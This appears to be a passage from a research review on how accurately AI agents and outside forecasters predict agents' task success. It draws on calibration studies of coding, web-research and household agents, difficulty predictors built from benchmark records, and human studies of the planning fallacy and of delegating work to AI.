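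Later models have not solved the problem. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, had models judge finished code without telling them who wrote it. The study included GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5. On average, the reviewers were right 53% of the time, barely better than a coin flip.

Outside models can still judge success poorly after reading the whole run. In *Confidence Reasoning Graphs*, King, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues (2026) gave two outside models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Qwen3.8-27B, complete logs of runs by GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and MiniMax-M3. On the harder problems from SWE-bench Verified, where the agents succeeded 73% of the time, the outside models' stated probabilities had AUROCs of 0.57 and 0.66. On a set of business workflows, where the agents succeeded 39% of the time, the AUROCs were 0.50 and 0.60, and the ECEs were 0.58 and 0.49.

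King and colleagues then tried a more structured method, in which a model breaks the claim that the agent succeeded into smaller claims that must all be true, such as "the reported bug is gone" and "nothing else broke". The model estimates the probability of each from evidence in the log and multiplies the results. Five claims at 90% each give an overall forecast of 59%, so the multiplication alone reduces overconfidence. With Qwen, the ECE on the three benchmarks fell from 0.18–0.49 to 0.09–0.13, while the AUROC fell on one, rose slightly on another and didn't change on the third. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the method raised the AUROC on all three by 0.05 to 0.17, so it can help a forecaster find real faults as well as lower its forecasts.

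In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), agents predicted their own scores and on average overestimated them. More reasoning had almost no effect on the error, but giving the agents more information about the task reduced it.

### While the work is under way

Kaddour and colleagues also collected forecasts partway through each run, again from a separate instance of the agent's model. They gave this instance the log up to that point and asked it to judge whether the approach was sound.

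| Agent | 25% of steps | 50% of steps | 75% of steps | Finished patch | Actual success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% | 27% |

Confidence fell during 97% of Claude's runs and 71% of GPT's, but it fell in both successful and failed runs. Claude's forecasts dropped slightly more in runs that succeeded (46 points) than in runs that failed (38 points), whereas a useful warning sign would show the reverse. Stopping runs when confidence dropped would therefore have ended many that were going to succeed. GPT's AUROC stayed near 0.52, Claude's fell from 0.62 to 0.52, and only Gemini's improved, from 0.49 to 0.64.

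In Barkan and colleagues' third experiment, the agents forecast their own success as they worked. Ten configurations of OpenAI and Claude models, including GPT-4o, o1, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, worked on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Each agent estimated its chance of fixing the issue after each of up to 70 tool calls, and again after submitting. Its instructions prioritized accurate forecasts over success at the task.

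The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and GPT-4o was the only model whose overconfidence fell substantially. The Sonnet models at first got better at ranking tasks by their chance of success, as their confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve. But their confidence on the other tasks gradually rose too, closing the gap, and their ranking became worse than it had been after the first tool call. Several of them ranked tasks much better again when asked to reflect on the submitted fix.

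Ranking improved during the run for all the OpenAI configurations except GPT-5.1 with reasoning. Over the whole task, from the first tool call to the forecast after submission, ranking improved significantly for only four of the ten configurations: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o1 and GPT-5.1 without reasoning. Models that reasoned before acting made no better forecasts than those that didn't.

More recent models learned more from their runs in *EmbodiedMonitor* (2026). Yang, Wang and colleagues had eight models carry out 100 household tasks in a simulator, such as finding and eating bread and then lying down. The simulator sometimes made an action fail or undid earlier progress, for example by making the agent drop an object. Before starting and at every step, each agent predicted which of the task's requirements it would meet by the end and stated its confidence that this list was exactly right. After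 finishing, it judged which requirements it had met and again stated its confidence.

In the table, AUROC is the chance that a correct list had higher confidence than an incorrect one.

| Model | ECE before | ECE during | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC during | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
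| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.84 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.34 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| MiMo V2.6 Pro | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.74 |

Before starting, the models expected to meet nearly every requirement. They lowered this estimate as they worked, and all eight judged the outcome more accurately at the end than at the start, though they still overestimated how much they had completed. Calibration improved for every model, though barely for GPT-6.1 Terra, while AUROC rose for five models and fell for three. The AUROCs are high compared with those for coding, but the tasks ranged from a single gesture to long sequences with several goals, and a model that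 could tell these apart would get a higher AUROC even before starting work.

The agents kept the same list of predicted achievements from one report to the next 87.5% of the time, and most of these unchanged lists still predicted complete success. When an agent revised its list, accuracy rose by 36 to 59 percentage points, depending on the model.

Mistakes about individual steps made some of the forecasts less accurate. In one run, the simulator made the agent drop a piece of bread. The agent saw its empty hand, concluded that it had eaten the bread and reported progress with 88% confidence, although the bread was visible on the floor. All eight models became more confident in their forecasts after false progress reports like this one, but the increase was smaller than after true reports. When a false report led an agent to revise its forecast, predicted completion rose by 31 points on average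 and accuracy fell by 27.

The largest improvement in forecasts during a run came in web research, almost all of it at the end. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested five open-weight models, from Qwen3.5-27B to Kimi K2.6, on 646 research questions, with eight attempts at each. Halfway through a run, the average AUROC of the agents' stated confidence was at most 0.60. It was still below 0.70 when the run was 90% complete, then rose to 0.85 at the last step.

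Li, Yu and colleagues attribute the jump to changes of direction. In one run, an agent had to identify a headmaster who taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. Its confidence fell from 70% to 55% over four searches as it tried different combinations of the clues. It then found a promising Wikipedia page, and its confidence rose to 85% and finally 95%. The agent's early confidence was based on searches it later abandoned, so it had little to do with the outcome. On the hardest web-browsing questions, GLM-4.7's confidence had an AUROC of 0.49 just before its last change of direction and 0.74 five steps later. The easier questions showed the same pattern, so differences in difficulty don't fully explain it.

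The main prompt in this study asked how likely the current step was to find useful information, not how likely the agent was to succeed. That could make the early numbers poor forecasts. But two other prompts that asked about the final answer produced the same late jump when the researchers tried them on one of the models. The agents also remained overconfident. Their average confidence was 77% halfway through and 65% at the end, although only about 31% of runs succeeded.

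### Why confidence rises in some studies and falls in others

The studies disagree partly because they use "confidence" to mean different things. Suppose an agent first predicts success with 80% confidence and later predicts failure with 95% confidence. It has become more confident in its prediction, but its stated chance of success has fallen from 80% to 5%. EmbodiedMonitor records both the prediction and the confidence in it, and the two often moved in opposite directions. The agents expected to complete less as they worked, but they were more confident in their final judgments than in their initial forecasts. Kaddour et al. and Barkan et al. asked only for the chance of success.

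How confidence changes during a run also depends on where it starts. The agents in EmbodiedMonitor began by expecting almost complete success, so their estimates had little room to rise. In the web-research runs, final confidence was 15 points above the average for the first 70% of the run when the answer was right, and 6 points below it when the answer was wrong. Confidence could therefore rise on average in a study with mostly successful runs and fall in one with mostly failures, even if the agents behaved the same way in both.

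The results conflict most sharply for Claude models on software tasks. In Kaddour and colleagues' experiment, forecasts of success for Opus 4.5 fell from 58% to 17% during the run, while the Sonnet models' forecasts rose in Barkan and colleagues' experiment. The experiments used different forecasters as well as different models. Kaddour and colleagues used a fresh instance, with a prompt that suggested looking for "signs of confusion" in the log. Barkan and colleagues asked the agent doing the work, which may have been less inclined to doubt an approach it had just chosen.

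The experiments also measured progress differently. Kaddour and colleagues took forecasts at fixed fractions of each run, before the work was finished. The forecaster may have marked the agent down for steps it hadn't reached yet, which would help explain why Claude's average forecast jumped from 17% at three-quarters of the run to 61% for the finished patch. Barkan and colleagues counted tool calls instead, and when an agent finished early, they carried its last forecast forward to the later steps. The later averages therefore include more and more forecasts from agents that had just decided their work was done, which could push the curve upward.

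None of these studies had the working agent and a fresh instance answer the same question at the same points in the same runs, so it's unclear how much of the difference comes from the forecaster and how much from the prompt, the tasks or the way of measuring progress.

How early an agent's confidence becomes useful seems to depend on the type of task. Li, Yu and colleagues also ran three of their models on 89 command-line tasks, where halfway AUROCs were between 0.66 and 0.78, higher than in web research. They suggest that an agent can abandon a web search without consequences, but a command may change files that it has to keep working with, so early progress better predicts how the run will end. Consistent with this, the agents changed direction in 50% of runs on these tasks, compared with 87% in one of the web-browsing sets.

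At the end of the command-line tasks, the agents' own confidence had AUROCs between 0.79 and 0.87, far above the 0.51 to 0.58 that Kaddour and colleagues measured for readers of finished patches. The models and tasks differ, but the agents also had more evidence, because they had run their commands and read the errors, while the readers couldn't run anything. Running tests is not enough, though, if they are the wrong ones. Cuadron and Gupta found that coding agents usually submitted their work once it passed tests they had written themselves, and that passing those tests barely lowered the chance of a mistake.

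## Agents against outside forecasters on the same work

*rTaste*, from October 2026, comes closest to directly comparing working agents with outside forecasters. Six models worked as research agents. Each received a recent paper on language processing, with its code, and proposed five small follow-up experiments. For each experiment, the agent wrote a plan, chose a statistic, set a passing threshold, and then stated the probability that the experiment would pass. The agents proposed 415 experiments across seven papers, with each model working both alone and as a team of several instances.

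A fresh instance of the same model answered the same forecasting questions after reading only the paper and the five plans. It couldn't see the code, search the literature or read the agent's reasoning. The other five models did the same, so every experiment had six outside forecasters.

| Designer of the experiments | Share that passed | Brier, agent | Brier, fresh instance of same model | Brier, average of six outside forecasts |
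|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 20% | 0.120 | 0.117 | 0.133 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 55% | 0.222 | 0.241 | 0.205 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 48% | 0.199 | 0.203 | 0.202 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 30% | 0.169 | 0.164 | 0.160 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 29% | 0.251 | 0.247 | 0.187 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 38% | 0.189 | 0.214 | 0.188 |
| All | 37% | 0.192 | 0.198 | 0.179 |

The difference between the agents and the fresh instances was −0.006, slightly in the agents' favor, with a 95% interval from −0.021 to 0.009. Both groups had some skill, since always forecasting the pass rate from the other six papers would have scored worse, at 0.240. The agents could still have a useful advantage, because the interval includes a lead of 0.021, which would be half as large as the fresh instances' lead over the base rate.

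The average of the six outside forecasts beat the agents by 0.013. GPT-6 Astra, the best single outside forecaster, matched that average on its own. GPT-6 Luna had the most to gain from outside advice, because its Brier score of 0.251 was worse than the 0.21 it would have gotten by always forecasting its own pass rate. A fresh instance of Luna did no better, so the problem seems to have been Luna's forecasting skill rather than its position as the designer.

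Four of the models were overconfident. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 were underconfident, unlike the coding agents in earlier studies. Part of the difference between models comes from the thresholds they set. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol usually required the edge of a confidence interval to clear the threshold, while the others mostly required only the measured value to clear it. In one case, four agents or teams tested the same idea, and reviewers read all four results as support for it. Three had set the threshold at 5 percentage points and passed, but the fourth set it at 8 and failed.

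The contest differs slightly from forecasting one's own success, because Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6.1 Sol carried out every experiment, whichever model had designed it. An agent that knew its own weaknesses as a programmer could therefore make little use of that knowledge. The plans also had to be complete enough for a stranger to follow, so the outside forecaster could see much of what the designer knew. In the team version, the instance that made the forecasts had not searched the literature or read the code itself. All three features make it harder to detect an advantage from private knowledge.

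### Predictors built from other agents' records

A statistical predictor can forecast an agent's success from the results of many agents on many tasks. The usual starting point is item response theory, a method from exam testing that gives each test-taker an ability and each question a difficulty on the same scale. In its simplest form, the chance of success depends only on the difference between the two:

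P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

Suppose renaming a variable has a difficulty of −1 and the login repair has a difficulty of 1.

| | Rename a variable (−1) | Login repair (1) |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker agent (ability 0) | 73% | 27% |
| Stronger agent (ability 2) | 95% | 73% |

The stronger agent has the same chance on the login repair as the weaker one has on the renaming, because ability exceeds difficulty by 1 in both cases. A computer estimates the abilities and difficulties together from a record of which agents solved which tasks. The formula assumes that the same tasks are hard for every agent, so it leaves out an agent's particular strengths and gaps.

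A new task has no results, so its difficulty has to be estimated from its contents. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, estimated the difficulty of known coding tasks from public results. They then had a language model rate each task on qualities such as how much specialist knowledge it needs, and fitted a regression that predicts difficulty from the ratings. For a new task, the formula combines the predicted difficulty with the agent's ability. If nobody has tested the agent, its ability can be estimated by adding one number for its model and one for its harness, provided that each has been tested in other combinations.

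The table gives AUROCs on tasks left out of training. The predictor without task information always forecasts the agent's average success rate. The last column uses task difficulties fitted to all the results, including the ones being predicted, so it is a ceiling.

| Benchmark | No task information | Issue text only | Text, code, tests and solution | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.718 | 0.786 | 0.845 | 0.945 |
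| SWE-bench Pro | 0.656 | 0.718 | 0.750 | 0.918 |
| GSO (speeding up software) | 0.718 | 0.710 | 0.774 | 0.916 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 0.732 | 0.789 | 0.799 | 0.932 |

The fullest version used the reference solution and the hidden tests, which a benchmark designer has but an engineer with a new bug does not. The predictor also benefited from seeing other tasks in the same benchmark. When Ge and colleagues trained it on three benchmarks and tested it on a fourth, its AUROC was 0.696 with SWE-bench Pro held out and 0.743 with GSO held out.

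These figures are also inflated because they pool many agents. Strong agents account for more of the successes, so a predictor can rank successes above failures using only each agent's overall strength. Krsteski and Meyer (2026) measured this effect in *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, using results from 497 agents. A predictor that gave every task the same difficulty still had an AUROC of 0.715, and one that gave each task the average difficulty of its benchmark had an AUROC of 0.806. Neither could rank tasks within a benchmark by difficulty.

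Krsteski and Meyer therefore used a rank correlation to compare predicted and observed difficulty within each benchmark. They tested 5,230 tasks from 17 benchmarks, in areas from mathematics to web browsing. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote out its reasoning about each task, and five smaller models measured how predictable each word of that reasoning was. The predictor combined these measurements with other features of the task. The correlation was 0.399 when the predictor had trained on tasks from the same benchmark and 0.225 when it hadn't. In a related test, it picked the harder of two tasks 68% of the time on familiar benchmarks and about 60% on new ones.

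Studying a single agent is one way to avoid the pooling problem. *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?* (Al-Haque and Johnson, 2026) used 45,769 tasks that Qwen3-Coder-480B had attempted about five times each. Its predictor used 54 simple measurements, such as how many files the repository contains and how many separate places the correct solution changes. When forecasting whether at least one attempt would succeed, the predictor had an AUROC of 0.863 and a Brier score of 0.129. Always forecasting the base rate gave a Brier score of 0.219.

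The problem description contributed little to this result. The predictor had an AUROC of 0.599 using only measurements of the description's language, compared with 0.846 using measurements of the correct solution. It reached 0.839 using measurements of the repository, which anyone can make before the work starts. But the researchers split their data by task, so the same repositories could appear in both training and testing. The predictor may have partly learned which repositories this agent does well in. That knowledge would help a company forecast work on its own code, but not on a project the predictor has never seen.

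Some tasks are hard for reasons that these measurements don't capture. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) compared 19 coding agents on SWE-bench Verified and found 12 tasks that none of them solved, although each correct solution changed at most ten lines of one file. In one of these tasks, saving and reloading a chart on a high-resolution screen doubled its resolution each time. The fix takes three lines, and human annotators expected it to take less than 15 minutes, but it requires knowing that the program stores the original resolution separately.

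Krsteski and Meyer's predictor rated one Django task as about average in difficulty, but agents solved it only 9% of the time. An OpenAI audit had found that the task description left out necessary information. An agent reading that description would have been no better able than an outsider to tell what was missing. A record of other agents' failures on the task would have been a warning, but such records exist only for tasks that agents have already tried.

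### A hard issue, a weak model or a bad run

A forecast of failure is more useful if it also indicates the cause. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (Shi and Assunção, 2026) separates three causes: hard issues, which most models fail; weak models, which fail many issues; and bad runs, in which a model fails an issue that it solves on other attempts. A hard issue may call for human help and a weak model for a stronger replacement, while letting the same agent try again makes sense only after a bad run.

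A predictor can have a high AUROC and still lead to retries on the wrong issues. Suppose an agent attempts 100 easy issues, with a 90% chance of solving each, and 100 hard ones, with a 10% chance of solving each. It will fail about 10 of the easy issues and 90 of the hard ones. Retrying either group of failures would solve about nine more issues, but the easy group takes only 10 retries and the hard group takes 90. A predictor that responds only to difficulty would trigger retries on the hard failures and miss the easy ones.

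Shi and Assunção studied what real predictors rely on, using 3,492 runs by seven models on SWE-bench Verified. They trained simple text classifiers on the agents' reasoning, commands and tool outputs, and tested them 20 steps into each run. For comparison, they scored each issue by how many of 16 other models had failed to solve it, and each run by its model's overall failure rate.

| Basis of the forecast | AUROC, all runs | AUROC, same issue | AUROC, same issue, weaker model succeeded and stronger failed |
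|---|---|---|---|
| Other models' failures on the issue | 0.924 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| The model's overall failure rate | 0.567 | 0.724 | 0 |
| Text of the run so far | 0.630 | 0.610 | 0.416 |

The last column covers cases where a weaker model solved an issue that a stronger one failed. A predictor that based its forecasts on the work itself should still have ranked the successful run higher more than half the time. The text classifier did so only 42% of the time, which suggests that it was mostly recognizing the style of stronger and weaker models. Adding its forecasts to the other two scores lowered the overall AUROC by 0.001.

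The 0.924 depends on 16 other models having already tried the same issue, so it is not a realistic target for an outside forecaster. It does show how well other agents' results can predict an agent's success without any information from that agent.

Each of the seven models tried each issue only once, so these runs can't separate a model's particular strengths from luck. To separate them, Shi and Assunção used two older Llama models that had tried 522 issues at least four times each. Differences in issue difficulty accounted for 53% of the variation in outcomes, and differences between repeated runs accounted for 42%. Another 4.6% came from one model being better suited than the other to a particular issue.

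That 4.6% limits what self-knowledge could add before the work starts, at least for these two models, because an outsider can also estimate difficulty and neither forecaster can predict luck. The models did have particular strengths. When the weaker model beat the stronger one on an issue in one half of the runs, it did so again in the other half 44% of the time, compared with 19% expected by chance. But this happened on only about 15 of the 522 issues. Two models from one family may have unusually similar strengths, so self-knowledge could add more in a wider mix of agents.

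### How early a bad run shows

Once an attempt has started, a forecaster might notice that it is going wrong. In *Continue or Restart?*, Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for such signs in 147,002 coding runs from four combinations of model and harness. They read each run only up to a fixed number of tokens and tried to tell successful from failed attempts at the same task.

After the first 20,000 tokens of a run, predictors that counted actions, such as edits and repeated commands, had within-task AUROCs of about 0.50, which is chance level, in all four settings. So did a 0.6-billion-parameter language model fine-tuned on pairs of successful and failed attempts at the same task. By then, 88% of the runs in the largest collection had already included a test, and 33% had included an edit.

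Evidence from later in the runs helped somewhat. In the same collection, action counts reached a within-task AUROC of 0.54 after 40,000 tokens and 0.56 after 60,000, when only 23% of the runs were still going. At the end of the runs, comparing the agent's edits with the reference solution still gave an AUROC of only 0.62, apparently because editing the right parts of the code doesn't guarantee a correct repair.

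In *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026) found similar limits with a wider range of methods. Within-task AUROCs were between 0.50 and 0.55 early in a run, though they rose later and were higher for weaker agents. Under a fixed computing budget, stopping runs early helped only once the within-task AUROC reached about 0.84 to 0.93.

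They also trained probes on agents' hidden states, and these were weak early in the run too. This is some evidence against the view that an agent knows its own chances best. Mammen and colleagues got good results from hidden states, but those could have come from task difficulty or from evidence late in the run. If a bad run left a clear early trace inside the agent, the newer probes should have detected it, though they might still have missed a signal that the agent itself can use.

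These limits don't apply to every outside predictor. The network that Gill and colleagues trained was much better at telling successful from failed attempts at the same task, but it had full runs and many labeled attempts at that task. An engineer with a new bug has no labeled attempts to use, and a predictor that needs the full run can't save much of the cost of running the agent.

A predictor that learns from pooled records can wrongly treat a long run as a sign of failure. Mehtiyev and Assunção found that an agent's failed runs tend to be longer than its successful ones. But when they compared different agents on the same task, the successful runs tended to be longer. Hard tasks produce both long runs and failures, so an agent that spends longer on a given task isn't necessarily more likely to fail. Agents that read more of the code before editing it and tested more afterwards succeeded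 more often.

Before any forecasting training, the stated confidence of Hathidara's 7B agent had a within-task AUROC of 0.677 (interval 0.628 to 0.721) over the first three steps on 45 household tasks. That is well above the early results for outside predictors of coding runs. The difference may come from the tasks, though, because three steps may cover more of a household chore than 20,000 tokens cover of a software repair.

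### The missing comparison

No study yet seems to have used the same tasks to score both agents' self-forecasts and a predictor trained on other agents' records. The closest comparison is between two papers that used the SWE-bench Pro benchmark. Kaddour and colleagues asked fresh agent instances for forecasts before the work on 100 of its tasks, and those forecasts had AUROCs between 0.53 and 0.64. Ge and colleagues' predictor reached 0.750 on the same benchmark.

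Much of that gap could come from differences in information and scoring. The predictor had the reference solution and the tests, and its AUROC was 0.718 without them. It had also learned from other tasks in the benchmark, while the fresh instances had no record to learn from. Its AUROC was calculated across many agents, so it could reach 0.656 without any information about the task. Kaddour and colleagues scored one agent at a time, so a forecaster with no task information would have scored 0.5.

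Some studies compare two forecasters on the same runs, but they don't compare an agent with a well-informed outside forecaster. Mammen and colleagues' comparison had no self-forecasts. Hathidara's included them, but its outside predictors knew little more than the agent's position in the run. A serious outside forecaster would also have the task and the log.

A fairer test would start with a forecast based on everything an outsider can learn from the task and past results, then add the agent's self-forecast. Shi and Assunção checked their text classifiers this way. If the combined forecast were more accurate, the self-forecast would have added information missing from the outside evidence, even if it was less accurate on its own than the outside forecast. Benchmark operators already record which agents solve which tasks, so they would only have to ask each agent for its probability of success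 before it starts.

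## How well people predict what AI systems can do

The engineer with the login repair probably has no predictor trained on thousands of runs, so the most readily available outside forecast is her own. Whether outsiders like her correct a worker's optimism is an old question about how people forecast each other's work. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, studied people's tendency to expect their own projects to go to plan even when they know that most similar projects ran late. They asked 37 students to predict when they would hand in their honors theses. On average, the students predicted 34 days and took 56. Fewer than a third met their own forecast, though those who expected to take longer generally did (the correlation was 0.77).

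In another of their studies, 123 observers each forecast when one student would finish a computer assignment. Every observer saw the student's deadline and the student's own forecast. Some also saw the plans the student had written while forecasting, some saw when the student had finished similar assignments, and some saw both.

The students expected to take 5.5 days and took 6.8, while the observers' average forecast was 8.5. Nearly half of the observers mentioned the student's past when they wrote out their thinking, but only one of the 41 students did. The observers were no more accurate, though. They were off by 2.7 days on average and the students by 1.8, a difference that chance could explain. Observers who saw only the plans still forecast 8.0 days, so knowing the student's record wasn't the only reason for the observers' caution. Buehler and colleagues suggest that the students were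 working out how to finish, while the observers were judging whether to believe them.

### When outsiders are the optimists

Outsiders can also be too hopeful. In *Crowds Believe in You*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) studied Manifold, a website where users bet play money on yes-or-no questions and the price of a bet serves as the crowd's estimate of the probability. They collected 6,150 markets in which 1,660 people asked about their own futures, such as whether they would finish a thesis draft by Friday. They compared these with 6,272 markets about outside events, such as elections and sports, created by people who had never opened a market about themselves.

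| | Markets about the creator's own future | Markets about outside events |
|---|---|---|
| Average final price | 49.4% | 42.8% |
| Share that came true | 45.0% | 41.9% |
| Overstatement, all markets | 4.4 points | 0.9 points |
| Overstatement, final prices between 20% and 80% | 9.4 points | 1.2 points |
| Brier score | 0.105 | 0.049 |

Some of the gap between the two columns reflects differences in the markets themselves. Among markets of similar size, length and price, personal questions were overpriced by 2.2 points more than outside events. When the same people opened both kinds of market, the difference was 1.9 points.

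The crowd's trading created the error. Nearly all the markets opened at the default price of 50%. During the first day, observers lowered the prices of outside events by 4.5 points, towards the rate at which such events happen. They lowered the prices of people's goals by only 0.8 points, although those also came true less than half the time. Observers did cut the price when a question was about a misfortune, such as falling ill or breaking a streak, and those markets' final prices weren't too high.

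People trading in markets about themselves supplied 38% of the price movement towards the right answer, while the creators of markets about outside events supplied 9%. Almost half of the traders' 38% came on the last day, when they may already have known the result or been about to decide it, which weakens the figure as evidence of self-knowledge. Nobody asked them for a probability either, so the study doesn't show whether their self-forecasts would have beaten the crowd's.

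Chen and colleagues point out that observers in laboratories know the person's history, while traders see little more than a stated goal. That can't fully explain the difference, because the observers who saw only a student's plans were still cautious. Removing the bias would not have helped much. A correction learned from earlier markets improved later Brier scores by just 1.5%, because the main problem with the prices was that they didn't separate the goals people would reach from those they wouldn't.

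### What one answer suggests about the next

People predicting how well a colleague will do a task can draw on long experience of which human abilities go together. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people apply intuitions from that experience to language models. Each respondent estimated how likely an unnamed model was to answer a question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, and then revised the estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgments on 79 kinds of task.

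For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing how a model answered one did not change anyone's belief about whether it would answer the other correctly. BERT, a small language model trained on the survey, predicted which pairs would change a belief with an AUROC of 0.81. Wrong answers changed beliefs more often than right ones, and people who saw a model fail an easy question thought it less likely to get a hard one right.

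Success at one task is weaker evidence of success at a related task for a language model than for a person. Someone who can work out what share of extra income a household will spend can surely do basic arithmetic, but Llama-2-70B got the economics question right and the arithmetic wrong. It also solved a puzzle about players swapping positions on a soccer team, then failed an almost identical one. It correctly identified what Hume considered the basis of morality, but answered incorrectly when asked which of two people had done something clearly wrong, one who stabbed a man or one who took away a son's games. A person usually learns arithmetic before economics and needs it to do economics, whereas a language model learns from text in no such order.

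When people infer a model's other abilities from one result, a better model can do worse in practice. Suppose model A can do only arithmetic, while model B can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which is easier. A user who sees A fail at calculus gives it only arithmetic questions, which it gets right. If the user instead sees B solve a multivariable problem and trusts it with all three subjects in equal shares, B gets the single-variable third of the questions wrong.

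Vafa and colleagues looked for this effect in eight real models, scoring how well people's beliefs fitted each model's results:

score for one question = *y* × *b* + α(1 − *y*)(1 − *b*)

Here *b* is the believed chance of a right answer, *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and α is the weight on doubting wrong answers. The user should hand over a question when *b* is at least α/(1 + α). GPT-4 had the best average score of the eight models for a user with a threshold of 50%, but the worst for a user who required 99% because mistakes had serious consequences.

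The reversal is weak evidence against larger models, because scores at the 99% threshold ranged only from 0.379 to 0.392 and the beliefs came from BERT instead of real respondents. The overall level of the scores is more informative. With α at 99, the score is almost entirely the average probability that users assigned to the model being wrong on questions it did get wrong. These simulated users therefore gave every model a roughly 60% chance of correctly answering the questions it failed.

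Participants in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) made the related mistake of expecting an AI agent's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence that they weren't. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, found that people judge AI by what humans find difficult. A failure on a task that is easy for people therefore lowers their opinion of a system too much, and they may pass up one that would have been useful. Human difficulty can also be a poor guide to what coding agents can do. The three-line chart repair looked quick to annotators, but every agent failed it.

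In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, 577 people used an AI tool that made errors in 10%, 30% or 50% of diagrams, on easier or harder tasks. People used the tool less when it made more errors, but, contrary to expectation, errors on easy tasks didn't reduce use significantly more than errors on hard ones. The experiment measured use, which also depends on how much effort a tool saves, so participants' forecasts of the tool's performance may have changed more than their use of it did.

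### From forecast to delegation

*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reports an experiment on how people's beliefs about an AI system carry over into their decisions to rely on it. Each of the 240 participants made 30 decisions about whether to accept the system's output or act on their own while checking grammar, planning travel and answering questions about images. The researchers scripted the outputs, so they knew the system's exact accuracy on each kind of task.

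Participants revised their beliefs in the right direction, but only about half as far as Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence, requires. Suppose someone believes the system is right 70% of the time, as firmly as if they had seen it succeed in seven of ten attempts. After one more failure, they should lower their estimate to 7/11, or 64%, but someone who updates half as far would lower it only to 67%.

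Participants' beliefs about the system's accuracy also carried over between tasks. Someone who ended one task with a belief 10 points higher began the next 3 to 4 points higher. Biswas and colleagues argue that rational users would start afresh with each task, but that seems too strict, because success at one task can be some evidence of success at another. Still, slow updating can leave a mistaken first impression in place for a long time. Participants based their decisions mainly on their beliefs about accuracy, so errors in those beliefs directly affected what they delegated.

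A small error in estimating an AI system's success rate can matter near the point where delegating stops being worthwhile. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models a worker using a system that succeeds 65% of the time. A worker who believes the rate is 70% may rely on the system too much, while one who believes it is 60% does more of the work by hand and may lose some of the benefit.

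### People and models on the same tasks

In *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (2025), Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues had 164 people and two chatbots play a game like Pictionary, guessing what sketches depicted. After five practice sketches with feedback, players forecast how many of the next 20 they would get right. They then guessed all 20 and estimated their scores. Each chatbot played 30 times.

| Player | Correct out of 20 | Forecast before | Estimate after | Average error before | Average error after | AUROC of confidence in each guess |
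|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.4 | 13.1 | 12.9 | 2.95 | 2.36 | 0.79 |
| ChatGPT-4 | 12.5 | 13.2 | 16.1 | 1.47 | 3.67 | 0.76 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.9 | 10.0 | 14.4 | 9.10 | 13.47 | 0.74 |

People estimated their scores more accurately after playing than before, while both chatbots became less accurate. ChatGPT's forecasts before playing had a smaller error than people's, but this may not reflect better self-knowledge. Its 30 attempts had similar scores, so forecasting about 13 every time worked well, whereas the 164 people differed more in ability and each had to judge their own.

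Players forecast only their own results, so the game can't show whether people would have predicted the chatbots' results better than the chatbots did. The results suggest that a person could have ranked ChatGPT's chances on different words quite well, because the words that were hard for people were mostly the ones that were hard for ChatGPT (the correlation was 0.87). But someone who expected Gemini to score like a person would have been off by more than 11 sketches, while Gemini's own forecast was off by about 9.

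Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, compared three models with the people in a 2008 study by Moore and Healy. People tend to underestimate their scores on easy quizzes and overestimate them on hard ones. The models did the same, but their confidence changed less with difficulty. The comparison is loose because the models answered different questions, as the 2008 ones weren't available.

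Moore and Healy's explanation also covers predictions of other people's performance. We know less about others' performance than about our own, so our estimates for them stay closer to what we expected beforehand. Suppose everyone expects to get half of a quiz right, but it turns out to be easy and everyone gets 90%. A player might guess 80% for herself and 70% for the others. On a hard quiz where everyone gets 10%, she might guess 20% for herself and 30% for the others. If people judge AI agents in the same way, they will underrate agents on tasks that are easy for agents and overrate them on tasks that are hard for them.

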